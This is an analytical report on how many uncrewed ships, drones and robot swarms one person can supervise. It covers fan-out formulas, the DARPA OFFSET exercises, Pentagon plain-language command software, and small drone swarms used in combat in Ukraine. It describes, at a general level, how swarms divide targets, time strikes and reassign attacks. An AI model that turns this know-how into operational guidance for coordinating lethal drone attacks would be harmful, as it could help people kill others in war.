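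### Who is left ashore

An uncrewed ship that stays at sea for months still depends on people aboard another ship to refuel it. In a trial before Defiant was ready, Mariner acted as the refuelling ship and Ranger carried the receiving equipment planned for Defiant. Both vessels had people aboard, but according to DARPA, nobody on the receiving side took part. DARPA kept the method close to ordinary practice so that the crews of the Navy's support tankers would have little to learn.

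People can board in port because DARPA's rule applies only at sea. Mechanics have to inspect the engines and replace what has failed, and others have to load the equipment for the next mission. The maintenance that a crew would have spread over a voyage all has to be done in port, so a yard may need a large team for a short time.

Somebody also has to watch the ship from shore. In 2022 the Navy set up Unmanned Surface Vessel Division One in San Diego to operate its experimental vessels. Software can keep a ship on course and clear of other traffic, but a person has to change its orders, deal with alarms and decide what to do about an unidentified boat. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, as in the earlier coastal patrol example. That is five people per ship if each watchkeeper supervises one ship, and half a person per ship if each supervises ten. The saving depends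 on how many ships one person can supervise, and on the communication links, which technicians have to keep working.

There seems to be no public count, like the Air Force's 168, of everyone these ships need, from the watchkeeper to the repair yard workers. It would be hard to make a reliable count from prototypes, because they have many engineers whom a working fleet might not need.

### The medium USV in late 2026

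The Navy will soon have enough uncrewed vessels to find out why they still need so many people. On 29 September 2026 it announced orders for 30 Medium Unmanned Surface Vessels, ten each from Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic Technologies. They cost $40 million each on average, and the first should arrive by the end of September 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*. Trevithick (2026) notes in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel* that the Navy has "persistently struggled" to build up a larger fleet of them.

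The programme had moved fast by the standards of naval shipbuilding. The Navy launched it in March after cancelling a year-old predecessor (Jamison, 2026, *Navy Launches MUSV Program, Seeks Industry Input on Unmanned Vessel Prototypes*). It then chose seven companies for tests at sea (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing*). Two other companies sued in July, claiming that the Navy had unfairly excluded them (Ceder, 2026, *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy after losing out on MUSV*). The order was smaller than the 36 vessels the Navy had planned to acquire in fiscal 2026 (Collins, 2026, *All About the Navy’s MUSV*).

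The tests covered whether each vessel could perceive its surroundings, follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and complete a long mission. A vessel needs these abilities to sail without a crew, but the tests did not measure how many people the Navy will need ashore. The Navy also has not settled how it will use the vessels. A new centre is to develop the tactics and training, and on 23 September the Navy asked companies for proposals for a second round of testing.

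Each vessel must carry at least two 40-foot containers, which the Navy can fill with sensors, repair equipment or other payloads and swap between missions. This keeps the hull simple, but people in port have to maintain and load the containers, which on a destroyer would be part of the crew's job. ExecutiveBiz's *5 Navy MUSV Updates GovCons Can't Afford to Miss* (2026) says the vessels will not replace destroyers, so in the near term the Navy will need their shore staff in addition to the crews it already needs.

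### Moved, automated or dropped

Some of a crew's work disappears when the crew leaves. An uncrewed ship needs nobody to cook, treat the sick or rescue the wounded. This saves a lot of labor on a warship but very little on an aircraft, which is a good reason to expect uncrewed ships to save more labor than the Predator did.

Other work moves off the machine. Moving the Predator's pilot to a ground station added satellite links and a separate launch crew. On a ship without a crew, the engineer's work moves to a shipyard. Sometimes the work moves to a contractor, which can reduce the number of people in uniform without reducing the total. Norton found that the Air Force used contractors mostly to maintain its drones on deployment, and in some cases to launch and land them.

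Removing the crew can also add work. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a 2012 Defense Science Board study for the Pentagon, found that the growing volume of data from the Predator had increased the number of analysts needed by 30 per cent. Yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. The board partly blamed haste. Engineers had built the drones to demonstrate remote flight, with little thought about which decisions a computer could make, and the Air Force rushed them to war. When people found new uses for the drones, the Air Force added staff to get around their limits.

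Automation can reduce the number of people needed. The board estimated that automatic take-off and landing could cut the Predator's operating costs by 30 per cent. It also suggested that drones could monitor their own condition to reduce maintenance, and that software could pick out the video worth an analyst's time. This last idea has become much more practical since 2012, as image recognition has improved. In *The Coming Future of Autonomous Drones*, Zenko attributed about 40 per cent of a patrol's people to the analysis sites, so automating analysis could reduce staffing much more than sharing pilots could.

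But an armed force may use the time it saves to do more. The board wrote about increasing analysts' capacity, and General Atomics advertised its system for controlling several Reapers partly as a way to fly more missions with the same crews. If software lets an analyst watch two video feeds instead of one and commanders then ask for twice as many patrols, the number of analysts stays the same, even though there are fewer people per machine.

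The other way to reduce the total is to stop doing some of the work. The Air Force could analyse less video or accept gaps in its coverage. An army that uses single-use drones avoids most of the repair work, because an FPV drone that explodes on its target needs no recovery crew or workshop. But the support workers whom Tollast listed still have to prepare each drone and get it to the front, and a factory has to build the next one. Drones in storage also need the frequent updates that Drake described.

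## How many machines can one person supervise?

Sharing a pilot between Predators saved little labour, because most of the staff did other work. Operators may make up a larger share of a force that flies single-use drones, so giving each operator several machines could save more labour there. How many machines one person can supervise depends mainly on how often each machine needs help and how long the help takes.

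### Neglect time and interaction time

Roboticists calculate fan-out from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level, including working out what is wrong, deciding what to do and giving the order.

Suppose a drone can search an area by itself for 120 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of its operator's time. While it searches, the operator can attend to eight other drones for 15 seconds each, and then the first one needs help again. The operator can therefore supervise nine drones:

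fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 120 / 15 + 1 = 9

Either doubling the neglect time to 240 seconds or halving the interaction time raises fan-out to 17. The pilot of an FPV drone has to steer it all the time, so neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is about one.

Nine is optimistic because it assumes that the drones need help one after another and that the operator never pauses. Earlier experiments found that people's performance dropped significantly once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Each drone in the example takes up 15 seconds in every 135, or 11 per cent of the operator's time, so an operator who stays below 70 per cent can supervise only six.

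### Waiting for the operator

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for the time that machines spend waiting. A person can solve only one complex problem at a time, so if two drones need help at once, one has to queue. A drone also waits if the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. The corrected formula adds both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

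fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With ten seconds of waiting, the example becomes 120 / 25 + 1 = 5.8, or about six drones instead of nine.

To see how long the waits are in practice, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Three people used each of four displays:

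- a table of times and targets
- a timeline with the same information
- a timeline that also warned of busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule
- a timeline combined with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds

Including the waits reduced the calculated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. Most of the waiting, 63 per cent in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones, happened because operators did not notice a problem. For example, they left an aircraft circling after they should have ordered it to fire. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues.

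Automatic firing did not solve this, and fan-out with that display still fell by 36 per cent. Users of the display that suggested schedule changes unexpectedly became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft, and long queues built up.

With only three people per display, the exact percentages are not very reliable, and Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit, not a prediction. Waits measured with four aircraft also should not be applied to forty, because queues get longer as the number of machines rises. But the finding that operators overlook problems matters for larger groups too, since an operator with forty machines has more problems to notice.

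### When effort grows with the number of machines

Fan-out treats every machine as a separate demand on the operator. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) draw on computer science to ask how fast the operator's effort grows as machines are added.

If the machines work independently and the operator instructs each one, the operator's effort grows in proportion to their number. It grows faster if the operator also has to coordinate them. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two vehicles pushing a box by its corners, where the operator has to keep switching between them to move the box and keep it straight. Four machines have six pairs that could need coordinating this way, and forty have 780.

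The supervisor's effort can also stay the same as machines are added. If software decides which drone goes where, ordering forty drones to search a city block takes no longer than ordering four. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes such software, which spreads ground robots over an area without a central controller.

This table shows how far apart the three cases are, using invented times:

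| What the operator has to do | 4 machines | 40 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Give the group one order (30 seconds) | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Give each machine an order (15 seconds each) | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Adjust every pair (5 seconds each) | 30 seconds | 65 minutes |

The operator's choice of method hardly matters with four machines, but with forty, only the first method is practical if orders have to change every few minutes.

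### Plays

Operators usually give orders to a group of machines through plays, named after the rehearsed moves in American football. Julie Adams, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, helped develop such a system for DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET), which tested large groups of small drones and ground robots in mock towns. In the university's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, she compares the operator to a quarterback, who chooses a play and adjusts it slightly for the weather and the opposing team.

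Adams's team, led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, called its plays tactics. To inspect the outside of a building, the operator, called the swarm commander, selected the building and the Surveil tactic. Software then chose nearby drones with the right cameras. Each drone planned its own route and could request a replacement and fly home if its battery ran low. The commander could also pick the drones individually, but this took longer.

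Before each mission, the team combined tactics into a plan with several phases. The commander could start a phase with a single command, sending out dozens of vehicles at once. Adams found that launching a plan hardly changed the commander's workload. Preparing a new play increased the workload, but it dropped again once the commander had issued the order. For this kind of work, workload depended more on the number of orders than on the number of vehicles carrying them out.

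Effort stays flat only as long as the machines can deal with their own problems. Suppose a commander has 100 drones, and each needs 15 seconds of attention every ten minutes. The commander would have to fit 1,500 seconds of work into every 600, which is impossible. If each drone needs attention only once an hour, the same 100 drones take up 42 per cent of the commander's time. Adams says in her interview that the vehicles must be able to recover from unexpected events without needing a person even every ten minutes.

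### The OFFSET exercises

DARPA numbered the OFFSET field exercises from one to six but cancelled the fifth. They took place at army urban combat training sites, and the groups of machines grew over time. The Raytheon team used up to 55 drones and 30 ground robots in the third exercise, and up to 50 drones and 60 ground robots in the fourth, at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state.

The final exercise was at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border, in November 2021. One person on Northrop Grumman's team controlled 174 real vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, according to Taranta and colleagues, who built its system. The Raytheon team had designed its software for up to 250 vehicles but had 183 in total, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023).

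The Raytheon team also measured how hard its commanders were working. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers yes, but its detailed results support a somewhat narrower conclusion.

In each mission, the vehicles had to gather information around the town, find an important target and secure it. Printed codes on walls and boxes stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and intelligence. Some of the codes had radio beacons that could put a vehicle out of action until a "medic", also a code or a beacon, revived it. The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and couldn't see the real vehicles.

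The team completed 20 shifts at Fort Campbell, each lasting 1 to 3.5 hours, and collected workload data in 12 of them. Rain kept the real vehicles indoors on 11 November, so the four measured shifts that day took place in a hotel conference room with only virtual vehicles. The software handled virtual and real vehicles the same way, and most of the later shifts used both.

| Shift (November 2021) | Real vehicles | Virtual vehicles | Share of estimates showing overload |
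|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 11th, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 11th, 16:30 | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| 11th, 18:00 | 0 | 17, later 93 | 0% |
| 12th, 08:30 | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13th, 14:30 | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14th, 08:00 | 93 | up to 118 | 0.5% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | up to 118 | up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 17th, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18th, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
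| 18th, 13:30 (two commanders, one measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

The vehicle numbers are those the team planned for the shift, and fewer may have moved. On 16 November the team put out 91 real vehicles, and the commander sent 74 of them on missions in the first 35 minutes, many more than once. The commander's total reached 103 different vehicles only after the team added 30 virtual ones. On 17 November the commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles carrying out orders at once.

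The evidence that one person on this team could run 100 machines therefore relies partly on virtual vehicles. Using them to study the commander's workload is reasonable because the controls were the same, but virtual vehicles can't get in each other's way or crash. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* refers to up to 250 vehicles deployed at once, but that was the design target, and the shift records show fewer.

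### Frequent but brief overload

Each commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that picked up how much and how loudly they spoke. A meter measured the noise in the room. Software used these readings to estimate the commander's overall workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100. It counted 60 or more as overload, a threshold Adams and colleagues took from earlier laboratory work.

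Their paper contains two descriptions of the results that seem to conflict. According to its summary, the commanders crossed the overload threshold "frequently", while the main text puts overload at 3.2 per cent of the estimates. (The raw numbers, 377 out of 12,181, give 3.1 per cent. The paper's figure seems to come from dividing by the normal estimates alone.)

Both descriptions are accurate. The commander crossed the overload threshold in eight of the 12 shifts. Based on one estimate every five seconds, the commander was overloaded for about 31 minutes in 17 hours, and never for longer than 4 minutes and 15 seconds at a time.

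The commander was overloaded more often under pressure than the average suggests. On 16 November, when DARPA brought visitors to watch, the commander was overloaded for 16 per cent of the first 35 minutes. Four minutes of overload may do no harm in a search exercise, but in combat a swarm could lose many of its machines in that time or attack the wrong target.

The 3 per cent is also a rough figure, because the team couldn't measure everything. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload with an average value from a model. One commander considered vision the largest part of the job, and the average could hide moments when the commander had too much to look at. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the team filled the gaps with typical values. But stress seems to have raised some estimates by speeding up the commander's heart and breathing,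 which the software wrongly counted as physical effort.

The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes, and their ratings were generally lower than the estimates. But on 17 November, the commander was too distracted to give the only rating due during a period of high workload.

### What overloaded the commander

The number of vehicles was a poor guide to overload. The highest share of time overloaded, 9.5 per cent, came during a conference-room shift with 26 virtual vehicles, but the next shift had the same number and no overload. The commander with 93 real vehicles on 14 November was overloaded for only 0.5 per cent of the time.

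Problems that the software could not handle were a better guide. On 16 November the commander launched all the vehicles at once to impress the visitors, and many blocked each other's paths. The commander would normally have waited for the vehicles to resolve this themselves, but with an audience started giving new orders within minutes, and the workload rose. The longest overload that day lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. It came after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries.

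The next day, gusts reached 28 miles per hour and the radio network failed repeatedly. The record 4 minutes and 15 seconds of overload happened while the team was restarting its systems and the commander was issuing orders that didn't go through. Later in the shift, some of the older drones began falling from the sky. The commander could not call the rest back until the display started receiving their positions again.

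Choosing vehicles by hand was another common cause. When real and virtual vehicles were mixed, the software sometimes assigned real ones to a task meant for virtual ones, which could have endangered people in the launch area. The commander then had to pick out safe vehicles one at a time, so the work grew with the number of vehicles instead of staying constant. One commander described feeling "red lined" when this went on for long.

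That comment conflicts with Adams's later interview, where she says neither commander reported reaching a point where they could not continue. The second commander did report that overload never affected their performance, but the first seems to have been less comfortable, at least when the automatic selection of vehicles failed.

### The people around the commander

The commanders had a lot of help. Team members placed the vehicles, watched for safety problems, changed batteries and ran the software that passed on the commander's orders. One person walked through the launch area with a radio device to revive drones that the scenario had put out of action. The researcher who collected the workload data also relayed messages to and from the commander.

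Changing batteries alone takes a good deal of labour. The drones flew for 10 to 20 minutes at a time. Keeping 80 of them in the air continuously, at 20 minutes each, would require 240 battery changes an hour, or four a minute. The team didn't fly that many continuously, but the figure gives an idea of how much work a higher control ratio would create for the people on the ground.

The two commanders had also helped develop the system. Both had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. They knew how the software chose a route and where it was likely to go wrong. One fixed a fault in the display during a shift. A soldier with a few weeks' training would probably manage fewer vehicles, or at least need longer to deal with failures.

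No enemy was shooting at the vehicles or trying to jam their radios. Even so, network failures caused some of the commanders' worst moments, so deliberate jamming could make overload much more common. Cameras could easily recognise the printed codes, but real people and vehicles would lead to false identifications that somebody would have to check. The commander saw no live video from most of the mission because the pictures had been too poor and the radio capacity too small in earlier exercises.

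The commanders also never had to decide whether to kill anyone. A vehicle "secured" an enemy by coming close enough for its radio to contact a beacon. If the commander had needed 30 seconds to judge each target, ten targets would have taken five minutes of full attention. The exercises are good evidence that one trained person can send large groups of vehicles around a town to look for things, but they provide almost no evidence about how many armed machines that person could control responsibly.

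### Directing drones from a cockpit

The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that would fly with crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. A pilot can supervise far fewer machines than the OFFSET commanders did, because they could give the swarm nearly all their attention and the pilot also has to fly an aircraft.

A pilot who is also flying an aircraft can supervise fewer drones. In the earlier example, each drone took up 11 per cent of its operator's time, and the operator could be busy for up to 70 per cent of the time. With the same limit, a pilot who spends half the time flying and fighting has only 20 per cent left, which is enough for one drone. If cockpit automation cuts the pilot's own work to a third of the time, the pilot can supervise three.

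Increasing neglect time helps more. If each drone can work unattended for ten minutes instead of two, even the pilot with 20 per cent to spare can direct eight. But a drone left alone for ten minutes of air combat has to make many decisions that a pilot might want to make.

Averages are also less useful here than on the ground. A missile aimed at the fighter will take all the pilot's attention, probably just when the drones need new orders. General Atomics' system for Reapers let a pilot hand a busy aircraft to another crew, but a pilot alone in a cockpit may have nobody to hand one to. The drones must therefore be able to carry on safely without orders for at least as long as the pilot is likely to be busy.

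### Orders in plain language

The Pentagon wants operators to be able to direct machines in ordinary language. On 13 January 2026 it announced a prize challenge, with up to $100 million in awards, for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. This software would turn a commander's spoken, written or touch input into tasks for many different machines. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, runs the challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026).

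Companies had until 25 January to apply. The challenge is a series of short development rounds, or sprints, each covering a harder part of the problem. A company must complete one sprint to enter the next, and nobody can join after the first has begun. The Pentagon plans to give successful companies follow-on contracts immediately and expects to make more than one award.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the warfare group, said people should be able to give orders by describing the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". OFFSET commanders had to do roughly that kind of clicking and programming to create a tactic. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, is an obvious candidate for translating the orders Donovan wants people to give, though the announcement does not require one.

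How much this would increase fan-out depends on how the operator spends the time. Suppose that, of the 15 seconds in the earlier example, the operator needs 11 to understand the problem and decide what to do, and 4 to enter the order. If speaking the order takes 2 seconds instead of 4, fan-out rises from 9 to 10. But suppose the software also misinterprets one order in ten, and each mistake takes 30 seconds to notice and correct. This adds an average of 3 seconds per order, and fan-out drops to 8.5, lower than with the menus.

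Plain language is more promising for complicated orders. Telling a group of machines to search three buildings, avoid the school and return before dark might replace several minutes of marking areas and selecting vehicles. But ordinary speech is often vague. "The buildings by the road" could mean several sets of buildings, so the operator would have to clarify the order or approve the software's interpretation before the machines move. Either takes time, and an operator in a hurry may approve the interpretation without checking it properly.

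Speaking to machines also competes with speaking to people. Both OFFSET commanders were already talking with colleagues by radio and in the room, and named this as a source of workload. During the longest overload, the estimates for speech often exceeded the threshold as well. An operator who has to talk to machines and people at the same time might prefer a button for simple orders such as "stop" or "come home".

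The larger gain may come from letting the operator ask the software questions. On 16 November, the OFFSET commander was overloaded for more than three minutes while working out which vehicles were active and which needed batteries. Software that could reliably answer that in a sentence would have saved much of this effort. It could also alert the operator to a machine in trouble. Operators' failure to notice when machines needed attention caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

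Donovan also wants the operator to keep a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why. The announcement sets no standard for this and no target for the number of machines per operator. A useful test would make some machines fail without warning and record how long the operator takes to notice, first when supervising ten machines and then a hundred.

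## What can swarms do today, in trials and in war?

In the OFFSET exercises, one person ran groups of more than 100 vehicles, but nobody shot at the vehicles or tried to jam their radios. In Ukraine the enemy does both, and operators report using much smaller groups, usually three to five drones and occasionally eight. The largest current claim, 96 drones for one person, comes from Chinese state television.

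### How a swarm divides its work

A swarm has to divide tasks among its machines without operator input each time. The machines first share their positions, remaining battery and what their cameras have detected, among other data. They then need a rule for assigning targets.

The simplest rule is to rank the targets. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile has worked this way for more than 20 years, according to a 2026 Economist article that The Straits Times reprinted as *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. In a salvo, the first missile attacks the most important target and the second attacks the next most important, so they don't all hit the same tank.

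Russia's V2U attack drone also has a way to correct misses. Each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which mark its place in the queue. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over that target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may go before its turn, taking the drones behind with it.

Another method is bidding. Each drone works out how well placed it is for each target, and the best bid wins. In this invented example, the bids are flying times in minutes:

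| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Drone B | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Drone C | 7 | 7 | 4 |

If each drone flew to its nearest target, A and B would both go to target 1, and no drone would go to target 2. A simple auction prevents this. A wins target 1 with a bid of two minutes, C wins target 3 with a bid of four, and B has to take target 2, which is eight minutes away.

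A better plan sends A to target 2 and B to target 1, and all three drones arrive within four minutes. The software has to compare whole plans instead of single bids to find it. Three drones and three targets allow only six plans, but ten of each allow more than 3.6 million. Good algorithms can find the best plan without checking every one, but they need up-to-date figures from every drone, which change as the drones move. A good plan found quickly may therefore be more useful than the best one.

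If the swarm follows the better plan but loses B on the way, the others notice that B's messages have stopped and divide up the targets again. If target 1 matters most, A turns back to attack it and leaves target 2 for later. But B's messages would also stop if the enemy had only jammed its radio. In that case A and B would both fly to target 1, just as they would have without any coordination.

The American company Auterion says its Nemyx software lets drones attack targets in order of priority and take over a lost drone's target. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer uses each bomber drone's distance to the target, battery level and remaining munitions to calculate when that drone should act.

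Serhii Kupriienko, the chief executive of Swarmer, calls a group of drones a swarm only if every member knows everything about all the others and can make decisions without a leader (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Drone warfare in Ukraine*). A group with a leader is simpler to coordinate, but the enemy could stop it by shooting down the leader.

### One pilot for each drone

Most drones in Ukraine work alone, each with its own operator, according to *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, a news item from Norway's defence research institute, FFI. Drake describes the same norm in his RUSI commentary. The Economist reports that even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it flies a pre-programmed path.

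Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy's study for the Australian Army, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*. Many of these drones explode on their targets, so a pilot may use up dozens in a month without ever controlling two at once.

Pilots also take time to train. Ukraine's military flight schools take nearly two months to qualify an FPV pilot and 39 days to qualify a pilot of the Mavic, a Chinese camera drone, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*. Both are longer than the three to four weeks Drake gives, which makes the case for sharing pilots somewhat stronger than he suggests.

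### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked four Russian airfields with 117 FPV drones that it had smuggled into Russia. It claims to have hit 41 aircraft. Ukrainian accounts suggest that each drone had its own pilot, so the raid was probably not an example of one person controlling many drones.

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the raid used 117 drones and "the corresponding number of drone operators" (Tyshchenko, 2025, *Zelenskyy on Ukrainian operation targeting aircraft in Russia*). The head of the SBU, Vasyl Malyuk, said he gathered the service's best drone operators at a control centre at five in the morning and took away their phones. Each operator was then assigned a specific aircraft to attack and given a model of the terrain around it (Interfax-Ukraine, 2025, *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'*).

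Neither man gave an exact number of operators. If the SBU launched the drones in waves, one pilot could have flown several in turn, but that would still be one-to-one control. Nothing in either account suggests that anyone flew two drones at once.

Software did some of the flying. Janes reports that the drones could follow preset waypoints by themselves, and that the operators probably took manual control near their targets. According to the SBU, some drones that lost their signal used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, and their warheads went off automatically when the drones reached the chosen target.

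In his RUSI commentary, Tollast calls the attack "swarm-like" and sees it as a sign of what the technology could do. But a drone that can finish its own mission is not necessarily coordinating with others, and the Ukrainian accounts do not describe drones sharing information or exchanging targets. The raid also took a lot of labour per drone. It required more than 18 months of preparation, and people had to build the drones and containers and transport them across Russia. Most of these people did not know what the equipment was for.

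### Small groups in combat

Swarmer's software provides the best-documented example of one person directing several attack drones in combat. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had been using it for much of the past year. Analysts called this the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*.

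A typical group has one scout and two bombers. The operator marks an area to search and gives the command to attack when the scout finds a Russian position. The scout maps a route for the bombers, which then decide between themselves which goes first and when to release their bombs. Ukrainian forces first used the software to lay mines.

Soldiers use far fewer drones at once than Swarmer's software is designed to handle. Swarmer designed it for up to 690 drones, had tested it with 25 and was preparing a test with 100. An officer told the Journal that other units had used up to eight drones at once, while his own usually used three and had done so more than 100 times.

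The software also reduces the crew from nine people to three (a planner, a navigator and an operator), according to *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025). If both figures are for the usual three drones, the crew falls from three people per drone to one. This is a large reduction, but the phrase "one operator, three drones" exaggerates it by leaving out the planner and the navigator. Neither figure includes the people who repair the drones.

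Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, has a different system called Pasika, Ukrainian for "apiary". The operator picks places on a map, and the drones fly there and circle while keeping out of each other's way. The operator can then switch between the drones' video feeds, pick targets and attack. The founders say Pasika is not an autonomous swarm, according to MEXC's *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders*, a reprint of a 2025 Forbes article. They claim it makes operations three to five times more efficient, but do not explain how they measured this. At the time of the article, users were controlling small numbers of drones with it.

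An operator in Ukraine's National Guard told The Economist that Pasika was highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones to stop. To see why this is plausible, suppose a drone takes ten minutes to reach the front and one minute to attack. A pilot who flies one at a time can attack once every 11 minutes. If five drones are already circling nearby, the same pilot can make five attacks in five minutes, but must then wait for more drones to arrive.

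Drones can share a pilot more easily on long flights. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes how Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, assigns up to five heavy bombers to one pilot. A target may be 35 to 60 kilometres away, and the flight takes over 25 minutes each way. Software flies the route, and the pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike.

If the pilot spends five minutes on each strike, and the bomber flies by itself for the other 50 minutes of its trip, the simple fan-out formula gives 50 / 5 + 1 = 11 bombers. The unit's limit of five is well below this, which leaves time for delays. The bombers also have to arrive at least five minutes apart, because if all five arrived together, the last would wait 20 minutes for the pilot.

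Ukraine now uses the same approach to deliver supplies. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026), the operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that prevent collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, and the operator takes manual control only in the last few minutes. The ministry says one battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, doubled its deliveries within a month with the system. The ministry does not say how many drones each operator controlled or how many deliveries the battalion made before, so it is hard to tell how much work the system saved.

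### Are these swarms?

Ukrainian officials and companies disagree about whether swarms have reached the battlefield. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, the head of electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, said in July 2026 that swarming software existed but was "not combat proven yet" (Rozouvan, *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*). But the company Swarmer reports that its technology has been used in more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024.

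Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Pavlenko uses "swarm" to mean software that coordinates a simultaneous strike by many drones without an operator's involvement. Swarmer's operator chooses the search area and orders the attack, so the system may not meet that definition. The 100,000 missions are also hard to interpret, because the company does not say how many used more than one drone. Swarmer sold shares to the public in March 2026, which gives it an incentive to publish large numbers.

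Tollast wrote in a 2026 RUSI commentary that nobody has used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, and most of the evidence supports him. The Pasika, Lasar's Group and supply systems fit his term "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" well. Swarmer's bombers come closer to a real swarm because they divide some of the work themselves, but they usually operate in groups of only three. Kupriienko himself said in 2026 that cooperative autonomy was not yet widespread. Swarmer had spent the previous six or seven months preparing its software for groups of ten or more FPV drones.

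In March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow part of the front, and The Economist suggested that swarms may have played a role. But a few hundred pilots with good timing could also have carried out these strikes, so the size of an attack is weak evidence of how many drones each person controlled.

The same caution applies to Russia's long-range attacks. Russia launches hundreds of drones at once, but Pavlenko says they do not arrive together after flying 200 kilometres, which gives defenders time to react. He also says Russian forces struggle to attack a distant area with more than ten piloted drones at the same time.

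### Claims from Russia, Israel, China and the United States

Russian companies claim to be catching up. Rostec, the state defence group, says it has successfully tested a system that lets one person control ten loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it. According to Soha, a Vietnamese news site, one drone finds the target and sends the target's position to the others, and the group attacks once the operator confirms the target. Software sets the order of attack and selects which drone records the result.

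The Russian company Kaysant says that one person can fly five of its Artemida-10 FPV drones simultaneously, without switching between them. The drones had not yet begun combat trials when www1.ru's *A swarm of five FPV drones per operator* (2026) reported this in May.

Israel may have used a swarm in combat before either side in Ukraine did. The Economist says the Israeli military was the first to use a drone swarm in combat, in Gaza in 2021, to find Hamas groups that were firing rockets. But it adds that outsiders don't know how the drones communicated, so it is unclear how much they coordinated by themselves.

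China has made the largest claim. On 25 March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a system called Atlas. One launch vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones, and a command vehicle can manage up to 96, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*. CCTV said a single operator could control all 96, as EurAsian Times (2026) reports.

In the broadcast, Atlas picked out a command vehicle from three similar targets and sent drones to hit it. This shows at most that the system can find and attack a target on a test range. Everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and experts linked to the state. The system also includes a support vehicle, so even if one person can direct 96 drones, others have to maintain and supply them.

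Flying that many drones together is not new. Tollast notes that American researchers controlled 50 drones from one ground station in 2015, and that an F-18 fighter released 100 small Perdix drones in a 2016 demonstration. A decade later, most groups in combat still have fewer than ten drones. The hard part seems to be making a large group useful while an enemy is trying to stop it.

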